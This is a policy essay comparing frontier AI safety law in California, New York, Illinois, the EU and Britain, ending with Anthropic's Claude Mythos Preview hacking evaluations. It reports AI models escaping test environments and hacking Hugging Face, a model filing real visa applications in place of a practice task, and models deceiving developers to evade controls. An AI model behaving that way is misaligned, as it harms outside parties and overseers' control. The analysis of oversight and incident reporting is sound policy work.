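In June 2025, the group that Newsom convened after the veto published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025). The report recommended a "trust but verify" approach and did not take sides on particular bills. It drew on historical analysis, modelling and simulations as well as empirical research. Lofgren had argued against SB 1047 that there was little scientific evidence of mass casualties from AI, but a government that accepts simulations as evidence can act before casualties occur.

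### The tobacco precedent

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) make the main objection to the call for evidence in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*. They agree that policy needs evidence, but argue that too high a standard can stop a government from collecting the evidence it lacks. To show how such demands can cause delay, they ask readers to guess the source of three quotations. One is from a cancer doctor who testified to Congress about tobacco in 1965, one from a 1990 paper against action on climate change, and one from Lofgren's letter about SB 1047. Each is an argument that the evidence does not yet justify action, and they are hard to tell apart.

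The resemblance is weaker evidence than it seems. By 1965 the US Surgeon General had concluded that smoking causes lung cancer, and tobacco companies had unpublished research of their own. The industry asked for more evidence to distract from the evidence that existed. In 2024 there was no record of mass casualties from AI for developers to hide. Casper and colleagues also chose their examples from alarms that turned out to be justified, but people ask for more evidence when an alarm is false too.

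They also discuss the hole in the ozone layer, which is a closer parallel. Scientists predicted the damage before anyone had detected it, and the prediction gave people a reason to look. Similarly, researchers predicted that AI models might help people make biological weapons, companies built tests for this, and by 2026 Anthropic's tests were finding that models gave meaningful help.

A good record so far is also weak evidence about rare disasters. The space shuttle *Challenger* flew nine successful missions before it broke apart on its tenth in 1986, and Casper and colleagues cite those successes as one reason engineers neglected safety warnings. Even if each flight had carried a one in ten chance of disaster, the shuttle would have had a 39% chance of nine successes in a row. If each new frontier model carried a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the first 50 would still have about a 60%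 chance of causing none. So waiting for harm would be a slow way to discover a risk most people would consider far too high.

The tobacco precedent is more useful as a warning about who controls the evidence. In 2023 Microsoft released Bing Chat, a chatbot that sometimes threatened its users. The company fixed the faults but never published a report on what had caused them. This kind of silence can distort the public record even if nobody lies. Suppose ten developers run the same test and three find a serious problem. If only the other seven publish, outsiders see only good results, although 30% of the models failed.

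Casper and colleagues also point out that five of the seventeen authors who called for evidence-based policy had company ties that their article did not list. One was Meta's vice president of AI research, and others had co-founded AI companies. A note added to the article later says that several authors had unlisted affiliations, but it does not name the companies. Readers should have known about these ties, but the ties do not make the argument wrong.

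The comparison with tobacco is also imperfect because OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all disclosed embarrassing incidents involving their own models in 2026, and tobacco companies rarely did anything like that. But outsiders cannot tell how many other incidents a company has kept to itself, which is the usual argument for compulsory disclosure.

### Fifteen ways to get evidence

Casper and colleagues distinguish between substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, and process regulation, which governs how they do it. In food law, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation and requiring a nutrition label is process regulation. They accept that scientific uncertainty can be a legitimate reason to postpone a substantive rule, but they draw the opposite conclusion about process rules, because these can reduce the uncertainty.

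They then propose 15 goals for process regulation. By their count in February 2025, the European Union had achieved nine and the United States only one, a government institute to study AI risks. Under the other goals, developers would register frontier models, describe their basic features and intended uses, and document their computing use, security measures and shutdown procedures. They would assess the risks of their models, have an independent third party do the same, and report how they planned to reduce them. They would label AI-generated content and, after release, monitor how people used the models and report serious incidents. The law would protect whistleblowers, give officials full access to the documents and the public redacted copies, and let courts compare a developer's documents with those of its competitors.

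The emphasis on documents is meant to remove an incentive for companies to stay ignorant of their risks. Lawyers often advise companies not to write down dangers, because the other side can use the record in court. A company that is liable for harm but has no duty to keep records may therefore prefer not to look for problems. This is a problem for Anthropic's 2024 plan, which relied heavily on liability after a catastrophe. If every developer has to assess and record its risks, it can no longer avoid blame by not knowing about them.

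One objection is that these duties would burden developers. Casper and colleagues reply that the largest companies have already promised to do much of the work, such as risk assessments and staged releases. Another objection is that disclosure could lead to stricter rules later. They accept that it might, but only if the evidence persuades lawmakers, and they argue that a democracy should not protect itself from information.

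That is a good answer to someone who fears the evidence, but a weaker one to someone who fears that officials will misread it. Casper and colleagues also call the risk of unnecessary paperwork "practically negligible". That seems right for registering a model, but an independent assessment of a frontier model takes skilled staff who could be testing something else.

### Two charges of circularity

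Someone who opposes mandatory tests until a danger has been shown may be asking for evidence that only the tests could provide. The old American chemical law had this problem, and Casper and colleagues see the same risk in calls for evidence-based AI policy.

In *Regulating What We Do Not Understand*, a chartered engineer who blogs as prof serious (2026) instead calls regulation circular. The engineer argues that rules based on speculative harms restrict the experiments that would show how large the risks are, which preserves the uncertainty used to justify the rules. Such rules can also shape a technology's design in ways that are hard to undo after a legislature repeals the rules, and they may protect established companies from new competitors.

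Both arguments can be right because they apply to different duties. Testing a model before release produces information, so the danger of preserving ignorance is a poor reason to oppose it. That danger is a better reason to oppose a long ban, because people discover some faults and many benefits only by using a model. A badly designed testing mandate could still preserve ignorance if the required tests were so slow or expensive that developers stopped releasing models in small trials, where they might have learned more.

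The engineer's essay proposes an observatory that would have access to data about how people use a technology, collect reports of incidents and near misses, and employ experts to interpret them. It would have a direct route to authorities that could quickly order changes to a system or restrict a particular use. Those authorities could act on evidence from tests and near misses before anyone was harmed.

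This plan is similar in many ways to the 15 goals. The observatory would probably need a law requiring access to data and incident reports, since otherwise it would see only what companies chose to show it. The plan differs more from a safety-first rule, because developers could release a model by default and the observatory would have to find a reason to intervene. Fast intervention might be enough for a model on the company's servers, but it would do little about an open-weight model.

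### What SB 53 requires

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the text of the law, which took effect at the start of 2026. The law covers developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning. Its main duties apply to "large" developers, which have annual revenue above $500 million.

A large developer must publish a frontier AI framework that describes how it manages catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only cases in which the model contributes by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping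 its developer's or user's control.

The framework must explain how the company decides which capabilities are dangerous, what it does about them, how it uses outside assessors and how it protects unreleased models from theft. It must also cover the company's internal use of its models. When the company releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results and how much outside evaluators were involved. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months.

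SB 53 also prohibits materially false statements about catastrophic risk, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. It protects employees responsible for safety who report serious dangers or violations. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days. If they discover an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

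Under SB 53, each company writes its own framework and must then "comply with" it, which makes the framework legally binding. Anthropic proposed something similar in 2024 and supported SB 53. To penalise a developer, the state might have to show that the developer broke its own framework, failed to publish something or misled the public, but it does not have to show that the model is dangerous. If the developer has followed its framework and reported the risks honestly, SB 53 gives the state no power to stop the release.

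Suppose again that the evidence puts the probability of a biological catastrophe anywhere between 1 in a million and 1 in 1,000. Under SB 53, a developer could publish a summary of this finding and release the model, unless its own framework required it to hold the model back. A developer that promises to withhold a model in such cases takes on a legal risk that a developer with a vaguer framework avoids. The law may therefore encourage vague promises, although customers and journalists can see how vague they are.

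### What the law leaves out

SB 53 does not specify any test, set a passing score or require an independent audit. The California State Assembly committee that analysed the bill called it "very light-touch" and listed the concessions its supporters had made to address opposition. They removed independent audits that would have started in 2030, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, and narrowed some categories of critical safety incident to cases in which someone was actually harmed. They also cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company at the new threshold.

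By a rough count, the law fully achieves six of the 15 goals: basic information about models, internal risk assessments, plans to reduce risk, information on security, whistleblower protection and incident reports. It partly achieves two more, because companies must reveal how much they used outside evaluators and publish some of their documents. It does not require developers to register models or disclose how much computing power they use. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) similarly describes the law as "foundational but limited".

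Without a common standard, the disclosures are less useful for the trajectory analysis that Newsom had wanted. If two companies use different tests, or one company changes its tests between models, their summaries may not show whether the danger is growing. The legislature called for "standardized, and objective reporting" in its findings, but the law lets each developer choose what to measure.

Newsom's best objection to SB 1047, that smaller models might also be dangerous, applies to SB 53 as well. The legislature wrote that it might need further laws for smaller companies and for models behind the frontier. A gap in coverage does less damage in a law meant to collect information than in one meant to prevent catastrophes. Even so, a developer with a huge model and little revenue has to publish only basic facts about the model, not the results of any risk assessment.

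### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California* (Phillips-Robins and Singer, 2026) describes the differences between the New York and California laws as minor but meaningful. Both laws use the same thresholds for computation and revenue and the same figures for deaths and damage. New York will give developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). Large developers must also register with a new state office, which opened an online portal for registration in November 2026.

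Both states exempt incident reports from their public records laws. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a report might describe a security flaw that nobody has fixed. But the exemptions also prevent outside researchers from using the reports to check what a company has published. California will release only anonymous, combined information about incidents, so the public may learn how many there were without learning which models were involved.

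Illinois's SB 315 adds an annual independent audit, which California considered and dropped. *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (LaRoche, 2026) compares the three laws and finds that each requires developers to report certain incidents, but none specifies what investigation must follow or what evidence the developer must keep. If a company deletes the records of what a model did, an investigator may be unable to work out why the model acted as it did. An annual auditor could arrive months too late to recover those records.

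### The first year

The state has not yet published any results of its own. The Office of Emergency Services must produce annual summaries of reported incidents starting in January 2027. Until then, outsiders have to judge SB 53 from what companies, journalists and watchdogs have made public. Two episodes from 2026 are particularly informative.

In July, two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment, reached the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The legislators who wrote SB 53 had worried about this kind of event, but *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that, according to the state, it did not meet the law's reporting threshold. OpenAI disclosed it anyway. Anthropic and Meta revealed similar escapes within days. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after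 the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that none of these events triggered the law.

The reason is the definition of a critical safety incident. Most of its categories require death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. Another covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, but only if this materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour. A break-in at another company that injures nobody can fall outside all of these categories. New York's definition is similar, so the same hack might not be reportable there either. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) explains that the hack was reportable in Europe, though future incidents may not be.

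The law was meant to collect evidence before a catastrophe, but it kept part of the danger-first rule, because some harm usually has to occur before a developer must report an incident. Near misses are much more common than disasters, so they are the best source of information about how disasters might happen. If one escape in 100 injures somebody, a law that covers only injuries will miss the other 99.

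In August OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California to strengthen it. The company wanted the law to cover models still in training or evaluation, and to make developers monitor them for serious incidents. It defined these narrowly, as conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. That definition would probably cover the Hugging Face hack, but perhaps not an escape in which a model reached the internet and did nothing there.

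The other episode concerns OpenAI's compliance with SB 53. In May OpenAI published a framework promising to give every new model a risk tier from one to three in each of four categories: cyberattacks, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. In *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, Nolan and Forlini (2026) found no such tiers in the reports for the major models OpenAI released afterwards, including GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI had instead assessed the models under an older internal policy. The Midas Project, a non-profit watchdog, pointed out that this policy has no assessment for loss of control, and alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 at least three times. OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied.

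Whether or not the allegation is correct, it shows how disclosure can work without a government test. The Midas Project, an outside group, compared what a company had promised with what it published and found a discrepancy. Under SB 53, such a discrepancy may violate the law rather than just break a promise. But the Midas Project could check only whether a rating existed, not what it should have been, because it had no access to the unreleased evidence. An independent audit like the one Illinois requires could judge the rating better if the auditor had enough access.

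A third company's conduct also shows how much still depends on voluntary disclosure. In October Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a real State Department website after a practice version of the form failed to load. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, notes that Anthropic itself reported this to the government. Nobody was hurt and the department processed none of the applications, but the incident shows that a model may replace a safe task with a real one when something goes wrong, which testers need to know.

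Two assessments published in the autumn are fairly favourable to the law. AEI calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Singer and colleagues call SB 53 "a critical first step", but think California needs better ways to evaluate models and must make sure the government learns enough about serious incidents. They note that once-hypothetical risks are now documented, such as models finding and exploiting unknown software flaws.

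That record supports the case for collecting evidence, but it is not clear how much credit SB 53 deserves. Companies disclosed the Hugging Face hack and the similar escapes although the law did not require it. The law may have encouraged a general habit of disclosure, or companies may have feared that someone else would reveal the incidents first. Singer also helped write the 2025 report that inspired the law, so he is not a neutral outsider. The public cannot tell whether the confidential summaries that companies send to the state are valuable.

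### From disclosure towards standards

Newsom also signed SB 813, which creates a framework for independent organisations to assess the safety of AI systems, and AB 1405, which creates a register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence. In November 2026 his administration recommended stricter laws (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Under these recommendations, the state would set baseline safety standards itself and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. It could also order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and limit the use of AI to design its own successors without human input.

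These proposals go beyond the bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, which let developers design their own tests. His office justified the proposals partly by citing dozens of recent incidents in which models had escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. Alondra Nelson, who co-wrote the 2024 article that called for strong evidence before highly committal policy, was one of the experts who advised on the recommendations. Her role is consistent with that article, since there was much more evidence by 2026.

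Supporters of disclosure could say the process worked as intended, with a light law first and a stricter one after the evidence came in. But Wiener told *Mission Local* that Newsom should have signed the original bill. The incidents that changed the debate caused limited damage, though California might not have been so lucky if the first serious failure had been an epidemic.

The new proposals would also move more of the burden of proof to developers, because a company would have to satisfy an independent tester as well as follow its own framework. How much more depends on what happens when the tester cannot reach a conclusion. If an inconclusive result blocks release, California will have adopted a safety-first rule. If the company may still release the model, the state will have a stricter testing duty but the same default as SB 53.

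## The European Union and Britain: a legal presumption of risk, and a refusal to legislate alone

Since August 2025, European Union law has required developers of the largest general-purpose models to test them and reduce the risks, whether or not anyone has shown that a particular model is dangerous. UK AISI tests many frontier models, but no British law requires developers to hand them over. In December 2026 the British business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, argued that Britain should not pass such a law alone, because companies might keep their newest models out of the country.

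### A presumption the developer can rebut

The EU's AI Act places its strictest duties for general-purpose models on those with "systemic risk", meaning roughly that their unusual capabilities could cause large-scale harm. The European Commission's *Article 51* puts a model in this class if it has "high impact capabilities", which the law presumes if training took more than 10^25 operations. That is a tenth of the threshold in California's SB 53. By outside estimates, OpenAI used about twice the EU threshold to train GPT-4, released in 2023, so today's frontier models are probably well above it.

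A company must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. If a company plans a training run of 5 × 10^25 operations, spread evenly over 100 days, the run crosses the threshold on day 20. But the two weeks start earlier, because the company already knows from its plan that the run will cross the threshold.

With its notification, the company may argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. The developer of a huge model that did little except translate text might argue this. Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, the Commission must reject arguments that are not "sufficiently substantiated", and the model then stays classified as posing systemic risk.

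The developer therefore bears the burden of proof, and the model counts as risky by default. Unlike a drug company whose application fails, a developer that loses this argument can still sell its product, as long as it does the testing and other work that the Act requires for the class. This is close to the two-burden position from the 2023 online debate, under which evidence about a class of systems justifies examining each member.

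Below the threshold, the Commission has the burden of proof. It may designate a smaller model as posing systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel, but it must find that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above the threshold. The criteria include the model's size, benchmark results and number of users. The developer can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons. This power partly answers Newsom's objection about small but dangerous models, although the Commission can use it only on models it knows about.

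### From the training run to the Model Report

RGPD's *Article 55* reproduces the main duties for models with systemic risk. The developer must evaluate the model with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. It must also assess and mitigate systemic risks from the model's development, sale and use. The article does not name a test or set a passing score.

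Most of the detail is in the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which independent experts drafted for the European Commission. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) wrote its Safety and Security chapter, which the Commission describes as relevant only to the small number of companies with the most advanced models. A company that follows the Code can use it to show that it complies with the Act. Under *Article 55*, a company that follows neither an approved code nor a European standard must demonstrate to the Commission that its own method of complying is adequate.

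A company that signs the chapter first writes a framework for managing systemic risk. For each model, it must then consider at least four risks: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI used the same four categories in the framework it published in May 2026. The company gathers evidence on each risk, works out how the harm could come about, and tests the model in ways meant to bring out its full abilities. It then estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be.

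Next, the company compares the result with the criteria for acceptable risk that it wrote in advance. It must leave a safety margin for what its tests might have missed. If the risk is too high, the company must not go ahead until it has added enough safeguards to make the risk acceptable.

The chapter also calls for independent external evaluators. A company can do without them if its model is about as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if it searches for qualified evaluators and cannot find any. If it cannot find any, it must treat the missing evaluation as extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. A lack of evidence therefore weighs against release, which was not the case under either of California's bills.

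Finally, the company sends a Safety and Security Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. According to BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a law firm's summary, the report covers the risks the company identified, its analysis of them and its mitigations, and is due before the model goes on the market. The AI Office may accept an interim report and wait up to 15 business days for the full one if it believes the company is acting in good faith. After release, the company has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. California allows 15 days for most incidents.

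### A duty to test, without approval

A company can release a model once it has done the required work and sent its report to the AI Office, without waiting for the Office to approve. The American drug law of 1938, by contrast, gave officials time to object. The European rule is closer to REACH, but stricter in one way, because under the Code the company must itself conclude that the risk is acceptable.

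Suppose again that the evidence puts the chance of a biological catastrophe between 1 in a million and 1 in 1,000. If the company's own criterion is a probability below 1 in 100,000, with a margin for error, it has to hold the model back. The same model might pass if the criterion is instead that it must not be able to replace a rare weapons expert. The Code therefore contains a safety-first rule, but the developer writes the standard and is the first to apply it.

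The AI Office can disagree afterwards. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the duties applied to new models from August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them by demanding information, access to models or recalls until August 2, 2026. Enforcement for models already on the market starts in 2027, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025).

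*Article 93* allows the European Commission to ask a company for mitigation measures after release if the Commission's own evaluation of the model has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk. The Commission can also ask the company to restrict, withdraw or recall the model where this is "necessary and appropriate". A company that does not comply risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million, compared with $1 million under California's SB 53.

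Once the model is on sale, the burden of proof therefore passes to the Commission, which needs its own reasons to intervene. By December 2026 the Commission had held its enforcement powers for only four months, too short a time to judge how readily it will use them.

The presumption has survived a round of deregulation. In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments meant largely to postpone the Act's rules on high-risk uses of AI. The Commission's consolidated text of July 27, 2026, which marks the omnibus's changes, shows none to the threshold or to the procedure for rebutting the presumption.

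### Too much paperwork, or too little power

Critics of the threshold say computation is a poor measure of danger. The computer scientist Sara Hooker argued in 2024 that the relationship between the two is too uncertain, and changes too quickly, for a fixed number to work. If developers needed only a third as much computation each year to achieve the same ability, a model that took 10^25 operations in 2025 would take about 1.1 × 10^24 in 2027, and the presumption would no longer cover it. The threshold also covers models that are years behind the frontier. Raising it would exclude them, but it would also exclude more small, capable models. Article 51 requires the Commission to update the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, but the figure was still 10^25 in July 2026.

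These are good reasons to doubt that every model above the threshold is dangerous, but the Act does not assume that. It uses the threshold only to decide which developers must assess their models for risk. A developer that thinks its model is harmless despite being above the threshold has the motive and the information to say so, whereas a small but dangerous model stays outside the rules until the Commission notices it.

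Industry's other complaint is the amount of work. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, said in July 2025 that the company would not sign the Code because it created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. Executives from more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the French AI developer Mistral, asked that month for a two-year pause in applying parts of the Act. The burden is probably modest for Anthropic or OpenAI, which already publish long reports on their tests. It is heavier for a company that has just crossed the threshold and has no safety team. The duties in Article 55 apply even to companies that refuse to sign the Code.

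People who want stricter rules worry instead that the AI Office is too weak. In 2025 the Commission said the office had more than 125 staff, but their work also included innovation policy and support for research. Evaluating a frontier model takes specialists, and developers can pay them far more than the office can. If the office accepts a developer's analysis because it cannot repeat the tests, it will be relying on the company it regulates, as the FAA did with Boeing.

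The timing of the report makes this worse. If the office needs a month to examine a report that arrives on the day of release, customers will have used the model for that month. The delay matters most for open-weight models, because nobody can recall one after release. A short waiting period for open-weight releases alone would address this objection without delaying other releases.

### The head of MI6 and the business secretary

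British officials often see a model earlier than the AI Office does, but only with the developer's consent. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, write that the UK's AI Security Institute has found dozens of vulnerabilities in frontier models before deployment. The institute has no legal power to make companies share those models, and it has not asked for one. Its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, published in October 2026, offers to help industry develop standards and says the institute is "not seeking to mandate requirements".

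On December 5, 2026, Blaise Metreweli, the head of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, warned the Doha Forum in Qatar that increasingly available and autonomous tools, added to rising international tension, could bring "unprecedented danger" (*Speech by Blaise Metreweli, Chief of SIS, 5 December 2026*). Constantin (2026), in *MI6 chief asks AI labs for pre-release testing and China hotlines*, reported that she asked developers in the United States and China to open their models to independent testers before release. She said that "released models cannot be recalled" and named risks including faster access to chemical and biological weapons and attacks on critical infrastructure.

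Metreweli wanted independent evaluation to become an established requirement, including for open-weight models, and compared it to the safety assessment of aircraft and medicines, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026). The comparison goes further than her proposal, because aircraft and medicines need an authority's approval and she had asked only for access and evaluation. She also contrasted annual AI spending of more than £2 trillion worldwide with the £80 million that UK AISI receives, or about 0.004% of that sum. This ratio is a poor guide to what testing should cost, because most of the £2 trillion goes on chips, data centres and other spending that a tester does not need to match.

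Reynolds replied the next day on the BBC. Constantin (2026), in *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'*, reported that he opposed making independent testing before release a legal duty and thought it would be counter-productive. He worried that Britain might take a legal step and find it had "lost access to the frontier models". He said that proposing rules with nobody to regulate was as bad as having all the companies and no rules. Corbett (2026), in the Press Association's *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*, quoted him as saying that it was "not as easy" as passing a law and watching the risks disappear.

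The two were partly discussing different things. Metreweli appealed to developers everywhere to accept testing, while Reynolds rejected a statute in one country. A minister could agree that every frontier model should be independently tested and still think British law was a bad way to achieve this.

The case for a statute came mainly from Parliament. In November the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, which has Labour, Conservative and Liberal Democrat members, had published *Guardrails for growth* (2026). The report lists ten gaps in Britain's arrangements, including no legal powers to obtain a model or halt its deployment, no independent checks on companies' safety claims, and no requirement for evidence of safety before release. The committee suggested that Britain might need a legal duty on developers to prevent harm. It also argued that a government accountable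 to Parliament must ultimately decide what risk is acceptable, whereas companies now make most of those decisions.

Some of the government's hesitation predates the access argument. In a House of Lords debate in June 2026, reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2026), one peer said that Britain feared impeding growth and pointed to the damage that regulation had done to innovation in Europe. The peer did not think regulation and growth were opposed. By October, the government was struggling to agree on how far its rules should go and which risks they should address, according to *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026).

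### Would Britain lose access?

Companies have withheld AI products from Europe several times, so the risk Reynolds described is real. Google opened its chatbot Bard to users in about 180 countries in May 2023 but left out the EU until July, after Ireland's privacy regulator said Google had not given it enough information. In June 2024 Apple said it would hold back Apple Intelligence, a set of AI features, because of the EU's competition rules for digital platforms. The features reached European iPhones the following spring. Meta withheld from European users some versions of its Llama models that could interpret images in 2024, and blamed an unpredictable regulatory environment.

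These companies cited privacy law, competition law and general uncertainty; none was avoiding a duty to test for catastrophic risks, and Google and Apple eventually released their products. A more relevant case is the EU's duties for new frontier models, which took effect in August 2025. OpenAI released GPT-5 five days later, in Europe as well as the United States. This does not suggest that a testing mandate by itself drives frontier models away, but it is only modest evidence because the Commission could not yet enforce the duties.

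Britain has no AI law, but it has also had to wait for products. OpenAI launched its video generator Sora in December 2024 but excluded the EU and Britain until the end of February 2025. Companies consider privacy law, copyright and their own computing capacity when they decide where to launch, so Britain may still get some products late even if it refuses to pass a testing law.

Reynolds's argument about size is better. The EU has about 450 million people and Britain about 69 million, so a company that accepts European rules to keep European customers might not do the same for British ones. That would depend on what the British rules cost. Suppose a model would earn £50 million a month in Britain and stay on sale for six months before its successor arrived. If a British test costs £5 million and delays the British launch by a month, the company still earns £245 million after paying for the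 test, compared with £300 million without the law, so it would have no financial reason to leave. If the model would earn only £1 million a month, the test and the delay would use up all the revenue, and the company might not bother with Britain.

On these invented numbers, a large developer would probably stay, and Britain would get the model a month late. The delay could matter a great deal if British banks and hospitals needed the model to find flaws in their own software while attackers abroad were already using it. A company might also stay away for reasons outside this calculation, such as fear that other countries would copy the law and each demand a different test. Britain could reduce both problems by letting the test run alongside the developer's own and accepting evidence that the company had already prepared for the EU or the United States. A developer that has written a Model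 Report for the AI Office would then have little extra work.

The access argument is therefore fairly strong against a separate British approval system with its own tests and an open-ended timetable, but weak against a duty to give UK AISI a few weeks with a model that the company already plans to sell in Britain. In Constantin's report on the interview, Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the Commons committee, makes the related point that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain.

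### What the testers could lose

Officials also worry that UK AISI could lose its early access to American tools if Britain creates a new regulator, according to a Guardian report cited by Constantin. Companies now let the institute examine models before they go on sale anywhere, and it has used this access to measure how well the models can hack. A British law could require access before a model goes on sale in Britain, but it would be hard to enforce against a company with no plans to sell the model there. A company that resented the law might also give testers only the minimum it required, such as by withholding versions without safeguards or access to engineers who can explain an odd result.

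This is a serious argument for keeping testers separate from enforcers, but a less convincing one for relying on goodwill, which has failed before. At a summit in November 2023, leading developers agreed to let governments test their models before release. Rowe reported in *MPs on AI* that within months the institute had been unable to get some developers' models for those tests, and that a committee of MPs wanted the government to name any company that had refused. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee points out that voluntary cooperation also does not guarantee that incidents will be disclosed, or that any action will follow when the institute and a company disagree about whether a model is safe.

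If goodwill is as fragile as the officials fear, the institute could lose its access even without a new law, for instance after publishing an embarrassing result. A legal duty would then be a useful backstop. Parliament could create a power that applied only to companies that stopped cooperating. The others would have no new obligations and some reason to keep cooperating.

Reynolds also objected that the companies are abroad. The Commons committee concedes that American and Chinese firms, outside British jurisdiction, develop most of the most advanced models. But how much this matters depends on how a company releases its model. If the model runs on the company's servers, the company can refuse to serve British customers, so Britain could lose access. But a company that wants those customers has to take British law seriously. If a Chinese developer publishes its model's weights, British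 users can download them regardless of British law. Britain then has little power over the developer but is also in little danger of being cut off. Reynolds can argue that a law would lead a developer to withhold a model from Britain or that it would fail to reach the developer, but rarely both about the same model.

The government wants an agreement between countries instead. Britain holds the presidency of the G20 group of major economies in 2027 and wants to use it for a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. Business Quarter reports that the prime minister, Andy Burnham, is seeking agreement on technical standards, transparency and independent verification. If several large markets adopted the same requirement, a developer could not escape it by skipping one of them. But negotiations may take longer than the few months between frontier releases, and any participant can slow them down. Burnham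 has kept open the option of introducing protections in Britain before the talks finish. If he does so, his government will have to answer the business secretary's objection.

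## Claude Mythos Preview: a danger shown, and the dispute over the showing

Members of Congress who opposed SB 1047 in 2024 had asked for evidence that advanced models were dangerous. On April 7, 2026, Anthropic published such evidence about its own new general-purpose model, Claude Mythos Preview. It said the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that it could not be released to the public yet. Under Project Glasswing, a limited group of companies and open-source developers would use it first, to repair important software. Over the following months, outsiders checked whether the model was as dangerous as Anthropic had said, and some concluded that the alarm was mostly marketing.

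### What Anthropic reported

An attacker must be able to find a flaw and build an exploit, a working method of using the flaw to do something the software's owner never allowed. Anthropic said Claude Mythos Preview had improved sharply at both. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reported that the model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser when a user told it to. The oldest flaw it found had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known mainly for its security. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model for an exploit in the evening and had a complete one the next morning.

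The clearest numbers come from a comparison with an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. In several hundred attempts to exploit flaws in the Firefox browser that Mozilla had already repaired, Opus 4.6 succeeded twice. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times and got part of the way in another 29 attempts. Anthropic also runs its models on about a thousand open-source projects and grades the damage on a scale from one to five. Opus 4.6 reached level three once and went no higher, while Mythos Preview took full control of ten programs with all their security updates.

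About a thousand runs on OpenBSD turned up several dozen findings for less than $20,000 in total. Anthropic had not specifically trained the model in these new skills, which it attributed to general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy.

Carlini and colleagues expected such models to help defenders more than attackers in the long run, as earlier automated bug-finding tools had done. They worried that attackers might make better use of the models before then. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) called Mythos Preview's skill at building exploits one of the primary reasons for its restricted release. *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update Anthropic published in May, added that no developer, including Anthropic, had safeguards strong enough to stop people from misusing such a model.

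### What outsiders confirmed

The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model solved 73% of expert-level hacking exercises. No model had solved any exercise at that level before April 2025. The institute also tested it on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

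Ten attempts is a small sample, so three successes are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The simulated network also had no active defenders, and the test did not penalize the model for setting off alarms. The institute concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended company systems once someone had given it access to the network, but said it could not tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

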